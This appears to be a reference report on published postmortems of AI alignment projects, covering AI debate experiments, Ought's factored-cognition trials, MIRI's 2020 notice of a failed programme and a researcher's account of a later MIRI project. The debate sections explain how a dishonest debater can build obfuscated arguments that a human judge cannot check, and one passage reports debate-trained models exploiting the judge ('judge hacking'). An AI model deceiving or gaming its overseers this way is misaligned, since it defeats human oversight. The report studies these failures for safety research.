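# Published postmortems of alignment research projects: what they recorded and what they changed

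## What a research postmortem is and where alignment's are published

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions and values, including future systems that may be far more capable than their makers. A research postmortem is a published account, by the people who ran a project, of how it turned out and what they learned. Authors also use "retrospective" and "takeaways" to mean the same thing. Since 2020, several organisations in the alignment field have published postmortems of projects that ended early or fell short of their aims.

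Postmortems have more to explain in alignment than in established fields. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), on the field's main website, the AI Alignment Forum, calls alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet share a settled set of methods, and notes that they disagree about how hard the underlying problem is. An alignment team often has no agreed standard for judging a failed project, as a chemist does when a reaction's yield is too low, so outsiders can learn little from the result unless the team first argues for what success would have looked like.

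Much of the work concerns language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates which fragment of text comes next. By repeating this step, it can write a sentence or an essay. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which are set by training rather than by hand. In training, the program makes a prediction on an example, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The same procedure, with different examples, produces a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "describes an injury" and "does not". Because nothing labels what each number does, developers can watch a model do its task well without knowing how it does so. Interpretability research looks for an explanation in the model's internal computations.

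Another common term is "baseline", a simpler or standard method that researchers compare a new one against. For example, a new interpretability tool that caught 90 of every 100 harmful requests to a chatbot would be less impressive if an ordinary classifier built in an afternoon caught 95.

### What counts as a postmortem

Several other kinds of document overlap with the postmortem, including the research paper with negative results. Such a paper can show rigorously that a method did not do what researchers hoped, yet leave out what the team expected, how long it persisted, and why it stopped. A postmortem can also lack a negative result, because a project can go badly without settling anything about the method. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, reached that conclusion in its postmortem on an attempt to build a highly reliable injury classifier.

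Annual reports are written on a fixed schedule, mostly for donors, and a failed project may get one sentence or none. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, published its postmortem as a passage in a general update in 2020, where it said that its undisclosed research had fallen short.

An organisation can announce a new strategy without saying how the old work went. It may deprioritise a line of research, which means moving people and effort away from it without declaring it worthless. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it was deprioritising work on a tool called the sparse autoencoder. Its post still counts as a postmortem, because the team also described the experiments and disappointments behind the decision.

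Critics outside a project can judge it more sharply than its members, who have reputations and funding to protect. But critics rarely know what the team privately expected, which attempts it abandoned, or when its doubts began. Only insiders can supply that information, which is the reason to reserve the word "postmortem" for their accounts and also a reason to read those accounts with some suspicion.

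Incident reports also differ from project postmortems, because they describe what a model did on a particular occasion, and a research project can succeed or fail without any such event. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* (2026) says that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour it had observed while training or evaluating its models. OpenAI also published a framework for releasing such reports sooner, even before it has fully explained the behaviour. These reports are still closer than most research retrospectives to the software postmortems on which the genre was modelled.

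### The precedent in software engineering

Companies that run large online services commonly write a postmortem after an outage. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from Google's guide to keeping such services running, defines the document as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to contain it, its root causes, and the follow-up work that should stop it from recurring. Teams agree beforehand on what triggers a postmortem, such as downtime past a certain threshold, any loss of data, or a failure of the monitoring systems. Senior engineers review the first draft, checking among other things whether the analysis of causes goes deep enough, because "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed." The finished text joins a repository of past incidents.

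The central rule is blamelessness, which Google traces to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. A blameless postmortem identifies the causes of an incident without blaming any person or team, on the assumption that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy argued for the rule in a 2012 essay, which he reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. An engineer who expects punishment withholds details. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, the next accident becomes more likely, and the cycle repeats. Allspaw therefore wanted the engineers closest to an accident to say what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they assumed. Their actions must have made sense to them at the time, and the investigator has to find out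 why. The essay gave no practical guidance, but Etsy (2016) later published a guide for people who lead postmortem discussions.

It is harder to say how well the practice works. Google's engineers credit it with fewer outages but give no figures in the chapter, and Allspaw's argument depends on how plausible the cycle of silence sounds.

The engineering postmortem also transfers awkwardly to research. Everyone notices an outage, but a project that slowly yields less than hoped never crosses a clear threshold, so the researchers decide for themselves whether there is anything to write up. Google's engineers write mainly for colleagues, whereas alignment researchers write for a public that includes their funders and critics. Engineers can often test a diagnosis by repairing the fault and seeing whether it comes back, but a research team seldom runs the same project twice, so its explanation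 of the failure usually remains an informed guess. Allspaw's question still applies, because the next team gains most from learning why the plan looked good at the start.

### Where alignment postmortems appear

Alignment postmortems are usually published on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and on LessWrong, an older and broader forum on reasoning and AI run by the same team. The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018. Its lead developer, Oliver Habryka, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that one of its core goals was to make it easier for newcomers to get into technical research. By 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts.

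Only some 50 to 100 members could post on the Alignment Forum without review at that time, but under the 2021 rules anyone else could submit a text and expect a decision within three days. Rejections came with at least a sentence of explanation, and the text went up on LessWrong either way. Members can also promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum, and the software copies every Alignment Forum post to LessWrong.

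The AI Alignment Forum's rules on form are loose too. As a rule of thumb, it welcomed any thought that a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab, which easily covers a postmortem. Early users seem to have wanted this sort of material. In a survey during the test phase, 34 of them rated types of content from 1 to 5 by how often they wished to see each. Informal discussion of research methods, and of why people pursue one agenda over another, scored 4.1, close behind new theoretical work (4.4) and new machine-learning work (4.2). The sample was small and made up of enthusiasts, and the category is much wider than postmortems.

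Laboratories also publish on their own blogs, where they control the presentation and readers often cannot comment. On a forum, replies can come within hours. After Google DeepMind's team posted about sparse autoencoders, other researchers disputed in the comments what its experiments had tested. Postmortems also appear on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded a good deal of alignment work. It suits accounts of organisations, training programmes and grants better than accounts of experiments.

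Few of these texts go through journals, partly because the field's organisers chose to build a forum instead. The Alignment Forum's builders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that with the internet they thought a forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. Their statement survives in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry.

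Established venues also select for other kinds of work. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed publication for the field, say some careful work deserves stricter review than a blog post gets but has little chance at a machine-learning conference, for example because it does not improve a score on a widely accepted benchmark. A postmortem of a disappointing project offers such a conference even less. Workshops are an alternative, but in *An Alignment Journal*, a later post on the journal's features and policies, the founders criticize them for filtering poorly for quality and for not giving researchers a formal publication that would help their careers.

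In the same post, the founders say that feedback on forum publications is extremely uneven, that anything but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review, and that academia generally gives experts no credit for providing it. They are promoting a rival venue, which is a reason to discount their complaint somewhat, but readers of a forum postmortem still cannot assume that anyone with the relevant expertise has checked its explanation of what went wrong.

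It is unclear whether the new journal will change this. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions. It pays its reviewers and publishes a review summary with every paper, which would suit a text that is interesting mainly for its caveats. However, its founders chose to begin with foundational research and planned to judge papers mainly on theoretical soundness and on whether the work deepens understanding. An account of why an experiment failed might qualify, but one of why a team moved too slowly or aimed too high probably would not.

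### The LessWrong Review

Forum posts get one form of delayed scrutiny in the annual LessWrong Review, in which users reassess older posts, deliberately waiting until the first excitement has faded and flaws have had time to surface. The organisers liken it to peer review. Most of it takes place in December and January. Users judged the posts of 2019 at the end of 2020, for example, when each post was between one and two years old.

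*Are we full of bullshit?*, written by one of the team's sceptics about the exercise, sets out the procedure for posts from 2024. Users first nominate posts by voting for them, and a post needs two positive votes to go further. A month of written reviews follows, and posts with at least one review reach a final vote. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them: strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9 uses 45. These figures fit the formula n(n + 1)/2 for a vote of strength n. A voter can therefore give at most eleven posts a 9.

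For postmortems, the written reviews matter more than the ranking. The organisers want reviewers to give specific information, such as how a post changed their plans or what misunderstanding it spread. They also invite people to share what they have learned since writing their own posts. Evidence about whether a text affected anyone else's work is hard to find elsewhere.

Participants in the Review openly discuss its weaknesses. One reader objected that a process for collecting valued posts cannot reveal whether the community believes false things, because nobody looks for refutations, and suggested an "anti-review" of posts that had been popular and wrong. Another participant answered that anyone can compare a post's original votes with its result in the Review, and that users sometimes nominate posts because they think them bad. The rules also create an odd incentive, because a critic who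 writes the first review of a post qualifies it for the final vote. In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, the organisers conceded that users had never had much incentive to write careful reviews, and that the site had used prizes to make up for this. They responded by displaying any review with at least 10 points of karma, the site's measure of readers' approval, wherever the site features the post.

The objection about refutation applies less to postmortems, since their authors have already acknowledged a disappointment. The bigger limit is that a post without nominations is not reassessed, and a modest account of a small project may not get two votes. The EA Forum ran its own version in 2021, covering writing from its first decade.

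### Seven cases and six questions

The seven cases below run from 2020 to 2026. They differ a good deal in length and candour.

| Organisation | Date | What the project attempted | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI; Ought | 2020 | Getting reliable answers to hard questions through debate, or by splitting the questions into small steps | Reports on the experiments |
| MIRI | 2020 | A research programme that MIRI kept undisclosed | Passage in a general update |
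| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2022 | A prize for ways of getting a model to report what it knows, even where a human would believe something else | Announcement of the prize's results |
| Redwood Research | 2022 | A classifier that would almost never miss an injury in a piece of fiction | "Takeaways" post, after an earlier and rosier one |
| Google DeepMind | 2023 | Tracing how a language model recalls facts | Series of posts |
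| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Making practical use of sparse autoencoders | Post on negative results and the decision to deprioritise |
| Coordinal; a five-week alignment programme | 2026 | Running a new organisation, and a short programme | Retrospectives by the people in charge |

Documents this different need a common set of questions, and six will do.

1. What did the team promise? The best evidence comes from before the outcome, because people tend to remember their hopes as more modest than they were.
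2. What happened? This covers the results, and also whether the team finished what it had planned.
3. What cause did the authors give? A cause may lie in the idea, in the execution or in the choice of problem, and each implies different advice for a successor.
4. What did they decide? Stopping, shrinking the project and starting again on an easier version are different decisions, and authors do not always distinguish them clearly.
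5. What did they leave unsaid? Outsiders can answer this only in part. They can notice that an account omits the cost or the staff time, but not an abandoned experiment that nobody ever mentioned.
6. What did the authors do next? Their later work shows whether they acted on the lesson they had drawn.

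## The 2020 reports on debate and factored cognition experiments

In 2020, OpenAI and a nonprofit research group called Ought published accounts of experiments in which people stood in for AI systems. Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, but this stops working once the model knows more than the raters do, and both groups were working on that problem. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared it to paying a physicist according to how good her answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and incorrect work. Researchers can study the problem without advanced AI by having an expert play the strong model and a layperson play the supervisor.

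William Saunders, the first-named author of Ought's report, also built the web interface for OpenAI's debates, and OpenAI's Beth Barnes gave feedback on Ought's draft. The two reports are therefore not fully independent, though the groups tested different methods.

### Debate and its first trials

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and developers train the model by having it play against itself. The scheme depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. A judge who could not work out the answer alone may still be able to check the one step that an honest debater points to.

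Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In the analogy, the judge is an algorithm that must finish quickly, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge gets the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, though solving them may take exponentially long.

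Barnes and her colleagues tested debate with human participants in the second half of 2019. At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk were to judge the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of guesses made before reading anything and guesses made after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers tended to rush. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but their verdicts were still unreliable.

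The team then replaced the statistical comparison with a blunter test. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. The researchers wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, so a small edge over a baseline would not have reassured them. They described success as a set of rules that held up against the hardest questions and the most devious debaters they could find. Ideally, a negative result would be a precisely stated problem that showed why debate could not work for some class of questions.

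Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted questions that debaters understood deeply and that still confused attentive judges. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happened, but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily explain why.

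### How the rules changed

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could dodge questions. One pretended not to understand an awkward question about ice and asked the other side a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still stood, and both debaters ended up repeating the most persuasive part of their case.

The team responded with a structure that forced the debate to narrow. In each round, both debaters write a short argument of two to four claims and then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the sole subject of the next round, and so on until the dispute is small enough to judge. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The researchers let the dishonest side choose which objection to pursue, to avoid making their rules look better than they were.

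Narrowing also showed that a debater with 250 characters can rarely define terms precisely. One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with its trapped air, or the ice alone. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases. A debater challenged on one step used the meaning that made that step true, then switched to the other meaning when the challenge moved to another step.

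The remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent frozen at the moment of the original statement, which does not know how the debate went on. The copy's answer either clarifies the statement, so that the honest debater knows which step to attack, or contradicts what the opponent says later. Because people cannot be copied, the human players rewound the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side and replayed it from there. The researchers also considered teams of two, in which a partner who had seen only the early rounds would answer. In theory, cross-examination extended the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which is thought to be larger.

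By December 2020 the list of patches had grown, and Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, set out the others:

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| A dishonest debater makes claims that are each true but together mislead | Debaters can also argue about which answer looks better, given everything said in the round |
| It is often unclear what makes a claim "true" | Debaters argue about which of two answers is better |
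| A dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question, so the debate never ends | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next |
| A debater who says 99.99% beats one who gives the honest figure of 98% in 98 cases out of 100 | Points depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |
| The honest debater knows that two claims cannot both hold, but not which one fails | Debaters answer each question on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers were correct |

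The evidence that these changes worked is weak. The researchers described particular debates that went better or worse and said that cross-examination seemed to help, but they gave no success rates to compare with the 90% target.

### The obfuscated argument

Barnes ran into the problem that eventually stopped this line of work while playing both sides of a debate about two water pipes. She was sure that, without friction, both pipes had to squirt water equally far, because a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirted further. She knew this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw, and under the rules an argument that nobody can fault counts as correct.

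Barnes and Christiano later named this the "obfuscated argument" problem. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with a 100-step argument in which every step must hold, and exactly one step is false. If the honest debater knows which one, she can lead the judge to it by saying which half of the argument contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. Seven such choices are enough to narrow 100 steps to one. The judge then examines only the false step, and the honest debater wins.

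If neither debater knows where the error is, the honest debater can truthfully say only that there is an error and that each step has a 1% chance of containing it. She has to pick a step at random, and 99 times out of 100 the judge finds nothing wrong with it. Checking ten random steps gives a 10% chance of finding the error. A 90% chance requires checking 90 steps, which saves the judge little over reading the whole argument without a debate.

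The judge cannot just distrust long arguments either, because honest ones can look the same. A sound 100-step argument can face a dishonest critic who makes the same complaint, that it has a flaw he cannot find. Suppose a judge who thinks the two situations equally likely checks ten steps and finds them all correct. This would always happen with the sound argument and 90% of the time with the flawed one, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%. Reaching 90% takes 89 checks.

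Some long arguments avoid this difficulty. Suppose a conclusion fails only when at least 30 of the argument's 100 steps are false. If 30 are false, ten random checks would find a false step about 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to tolerate mistakes.

They also described how to construct the bad kind. The debater starts with a false conclusion F and a related statement A that the debater thinks has an even chance of being true. The debater then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, F follows. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and finding out which requires knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128, each with less than a 1% chance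 of being the false one. Cross-examination helps little because the dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false and so can't reveal it.

A simplified example in their report concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know that it has smaller factors, because a reliable test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can choose a suitable number X and claim that no factor is below X and none is above it. The honest debater would have to know something about the factors to say which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because a judge might notice how different the two sides' arguments look.

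The researchers were more worried about physics. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long. Two of them had reached more than 20 and about 30 claims and were still far from complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, a requirement the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

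Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in debate might demand impossible amounts of computation. The experiments added evidence that people could often deliberately build flawed arguments, in ordinary language, that were hard to tell from honest ones. A reader who asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws was told that it had not done so systematically. The finding therefore depends largely on the judgment of the people who built the arguments, and it comes from one kind of question.

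The theory behind debate was considerably weakened. Barnes and Christiano argued that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for a debater to write out and for the judge to check. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of far more than she could prove to a layperson this way, because much of her confidence comes from experience. They turned to methods for checking what a model has learned from data, and thought that machine-learning experiments or theory would be more useful than more human debates. The following April, Barnes discussed debate and one such method, imitative generalisation, on the podcast AXRP (2021).

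This postmortem is among the closest in this report to what the researchers had said in advance a good failure would look like. They had asked for a precise problem, and they published one that others could work on.

### Technical replies to the obfuscation problem

Some readers replied at once in the comments under the December report. One suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge understands, so that the honest one could quote any unsupported sentence. The answer was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out, a limit the report had already described. Another reader wanted the honest debater to start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step, but a physicist may be suspicious only because of a feeling that a certain approach gets messy, which is hard to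 defend to a layperson.

Later replies used complexity theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. Under its rules, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially more. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole computation in steps a human could judge.

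That condition may be hard to meet. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post from June 2024, a model may reach its answer by a short line of reasoning that only another AI can follow, while the version in steps small enough for a human to follow is too long for any model to produce. Debaters would have to use the short version as a guide to the long one, repeatedly splitting the problem into parts and pursuing only one part each time. The natural ways of doing this bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

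*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for this recursive case. Under the older rules, one debater splits a question into subproblems and answers each, and the opponent has to pick out a wrong answer. In the new protocol, the opponent, called the "estimator", instead assigns each answer a probability, and the first debater, the "prover", has to show that one of those probabilities is inaccurate.

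The estimator can assign a probability of 99% to every step of the flawed 100-step argument. If the steps were independent, they would all be true only about 37% of the time, so these estimates do not support the conclusion. The prover now needs to name a step that deserves a different probability, but he does not know where the flaw is either. This is an example of computational indistinguishability, because no calculation the debaters can carry out distinguishes the truth (99 sound steps and one false one) from a 99% estimate for every step. The proof also limits how far errors can build up. If a prover who has split a problem into q parts obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q², or 1 in 10,000 when q is 100.

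The change makes an honest prover's task harder, because an estimator could lower its probability for each of 100 true steps by one percentage point. Together these errors would be enough to discredit the conclusion, though no single one would be large enough to be worth disputing. The theorem therefore assumes stable arguments, in which small errors about the steps barely change the probability of the conclusion. For such arguments, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

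Nobody knows how many important truths have stable arguments. The physics debates are a little discouraging, since honest debaters often needed a judge who was 99% sure of small claims. The theorem also shows only that certain strategies exist, and developers would still need training to find them with reasonable resources. On 2 July 2026, researchers who had used reinforcement learning to reward models for winning debate games announced that the models' proposals had become more accurate, but that the models had also begun exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which is called judge hacking.

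### Ought's experiment with movie reviews

All these schemes assume that people can break a hard question into pieces small enough for someone to check. Ought tested that assumption more directly. Ought (2018) called the idea factored cognition and defined it as splitting the thinking behind a difficult answer into small pieces that individuals can supervise without knowing the big picture. If this worked, developers could give the pieces to many limited workers, human or machine, and trust the combined result.

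By October 2019, Ought had moved from having people solve tasks in pieces to having them evaluate an expert's work in pieces, with more than 60 participants putting in over 150 hours a week. Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes the main experiment. An expert read a Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a true or false claim about it, and had to be at least 90% sure which it was. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals.

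Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and rated how likely it was to be valid. Each step had at least four judges. Ought combined their ratings and accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgments.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each level of detail it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true:

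| What judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim split into subclaims, each with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The result in the first row is weaker than it looks because the method accepted only two claims. Splitting the argument into subclaims gave the best overall result, but Ought said it could not tell whether this differed significantly from showing quotations alone. That comparison matters most for factored cognition because it tests whether further splitting helps.

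Even these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Other reasonable settings brought the share of correct verdicts for the split arguments down to 59% or 55%, and rejecting every argument would have scored 51%. Ought called the method "brittle" because the judges disagreed widely about the same step.

It also examined individual mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats", words that Ebert had used for immature adults. Clues to their age were scattered through the review, and the second expert could not fit them into a short quotation. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. For example, a review may show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes over two paragraphs, without any one sentence that says so. Splitting the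 argument had removed the context that made the claims true or false. Ought hoped that larger arguments, and rebuttals in the form of full claims, would fix this, but it had not tested either.

The report disclosed that Ought's own employees wrote both the claims and the supporting arguments, and that they chose claims that suited the format. It also noted that judges of subclaims sometimes had more text to read than judges of quotations, which should have favoured splitting. The instructions to judges also changed slightly during data collection.

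### From experiments to a research assistant

In its January 2020 report, Ought listed many improvements for the next round and hoped to reach arguments five levels deep. There was no next round of this kind. Ought later wrote that it had ended the experiments at the end of 2019, before the report came out, and had gone on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters. Someone who read only the report would have expected the experiments to continue.

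Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes factored cognition and debate as "yet unproven approaches" that a system would probably need to outperform people on hard qualitative questions. Forecasting was useful in itself, and Ought saw it as a place to test these approaches. While working on forecasting, the team found that the bottleneck for many questions was the research and reasoning behind a forecast, so it changed the plan again. Elicit became an assistant that searches and summarises scientific papers using language models.

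Ought gave its fullest explanation in August 2022, when it answered questions from EA Forum readers. The team said that it liked building things, that a product gave it better feedback, and that its approach needed users who cared about good reasoning. It also said that in the early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method, and that when an experiment failed, the team could not tell whether the task was too complicated or the method did not work. The findings seemed to depend so much on the task that they were unlikely to carry over to real use.

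This diagnosis is more useful than the one in the 2020 report, which proposed larger arguments and better instructions. It suggests that another round of experiments on movie reviews would probably not have answered the main question.

Ought saw the move as a continuation of its work on factored cognition and described Elicit as an implementation of it. In Ought's example, the software can break the question of whether a study was double-blind into smaller ones, such as whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo, which a small model can answer and a person can check. By August 2022 more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month. Ought's *Updates* records that Elicit later became an independent company with $9 million in venture funding. Those numbers show that researchers found the tool useful, but many of its questions can be answered from a single paragraph,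 and the movie-review experiment had failed mostly on questions that can't.

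## MIRI's 2020 notice that its undisclosed research had fallen short

In December 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that its main project had largely failed. In a report the same month, Barnes and Christiano described the flaw that had stopped their work on debate, so readers can study the kind of argument that defeated the method. MIRI had kept its research private, so its readers learned that the project had failed without learning much about what it was.

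Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI, a nonprofit, in 2000. In January 2024 MIRI recalled that its founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", mathematical work on how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to a new programme that needed more software engineering.

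### Aims and secrecy in 2018

In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), described the new programme in general terms and said that MIRI would not release the technical details anytime soon. The programme's most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for training models, with an equally general method that would produce systems people could understand and align from the start. Researchers also looked for parts of thinking that they could make transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and they experimented with alignment problems deeper than any yet implemented in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic.

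Soares called the goal of this research "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he had been confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and by twenty he had learned the concepts that mathematicians had worked out in the meantime. MIRI wanted to do the same for ideas like "optimisation" and "alignment". Soares warned that the new algorithms would not soon do practical tasks such as sorting cat pictures, and that for the moment people would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, which left outsiders with no test they could apply later.

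He was still optimistic, writing that none of the researchers expected the work to die out soon and that some hoped it might eventually lead to a way to attack every basic alignment problem.

MIRI also made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. Soares wrote that the team was in a hurry and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take time and help little. He added that some of the ideas might help others build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe, much as probability theory had helped people develop machine learning. Researchers who worried about this had found themselves avoiding whole lines of thought, and they reported thinking more freely when their ideas would stay private.

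Soares also wrote that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, to get useful criticism from outside and to show donors that its work deserved support. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but thought that secrecy would still speed up the research significantly.

### The announcement of December 2020

In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, reported "limited progress" in the research that MIRI's leaders had been most excited about. A year earlier, they had felt they were making steady progress, though the concrete results had disappointed them. After pushing the research further, they had become more pessimistic.

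Soares described the project's aim as practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on anything like gradient descent. He said it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. He also said that, given how soon they thought AI might match human abilities in general, they valued a project moving this slowly less than a new one with a real chance of working.

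MIRI had no replacement ready for the old research. Some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue that research, and others were exploring different ideas. MIRI was considering whether to support several unrelated approaches, commit to one new approach, or use parts of the old theory in later plans. Its leaders did not become more hopeful about other groups' work, and they expected their next direction to look unlike anything popular elsewhere.

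The announcement reported the failure of one programme, not of theoretical research in general. MIRI was still doing public theoretical work, including work on a new way of modelling agents and a theory of reasoning for cases in which the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner is considering.

MIRI was also blunter on LessWrong, where its summary (MIRI, 2020) opens with Soares's words about failure, than in its newsletter. In the *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI wrote that there had been "less concrete progress than we expected" and that it was scaling the work back, but did not tell subscribers that its leaders considered the project mostly a failure.

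### What a reader could learn from it

The best argument for publishing even so bare a notice is that outsiders could hardly have discovered the failure on their own. MIRI had received about $6.4 million in donations that year, $4.38 million of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid. Donors now knew that its main research effort had gone badly. Researchers considering joining could reconsider, and anyone who hoped MIRI was privately close to a solution could stop counting on it.

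The notice gives little guidance to a researcher who wants to try something similar, because the three causes Soares suggested lead to different advice. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, a better-run team should try again. If the theory was wrong, other teams should avoid it, and if the subject was too hard, they might need more people or time. Soares could not tell which explanation was right, and nobody outside MIRI had the material to work it out. His statement also covers only the search for new foundations, so it is unclear how the other lines of work from 2018 turned out.

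Secrecy explains only some of the notice's omissions. MIRI could have said how many people worked on the programme, for how long and at what cost, without giving away a dangerous idea. It could also have said whether secrecy had helped. Soares had predicted that it would make the research faster, and two years later he was giving up partly because the research was too slow, yet neither he nor Bourgon discussed the prediction again. A lack of outside criticism can lead a team to carry out a good idea badly. There is no evidence that this happened at MIRI, but other organisations considering the same policy would have wanted to know whether it did.

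### Thomas Kwa's account of a later project

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes more fully how a MIRI project could go wrong. In this dialogue, which Kwa posted on 2 October 2023, two LessWrong users interview him about his time as a junior researcher at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, and several of his teammates add their own views. His project began almost two years after the 2020 notice and had a different subject, so it cannot explain the earlier failure.

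Soares loosely mentored the team. The team started with what he called the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Later it tried to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. The researchers usually examined a problem for a few days to a few months, then dropped it because they decided it was intractable or beside the point. Kwa thought they learned very little from these attempts.

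Kwa criticized how the project was run. Soares met the team for about four hours a day in roughly one week out of six. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said this would be harder on him. When Soares thought someone had misunderstood him, he became visibly distressed, and Kwa believed this taught the team to voice fewer disagreements. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, Kwa asked which side projects Soares would approve of. He worked on two of them on and off for a few months, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either.

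Secrecy made things worse. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas about how AI might work because he thought they were too close to insights that could speed up its development. Team members needed his approval to share anything he did tell them outside the group. But they were there to absorb his way of thinking, so they could not easily tell which of their own ideas they were free to discuss. Settling each case would have taken a long conversation about where the idea came from, which discouraged them from sharing anything. When they did talk to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. In 2018, Soares had named the loss of outside feedback as a drawback of privacy.

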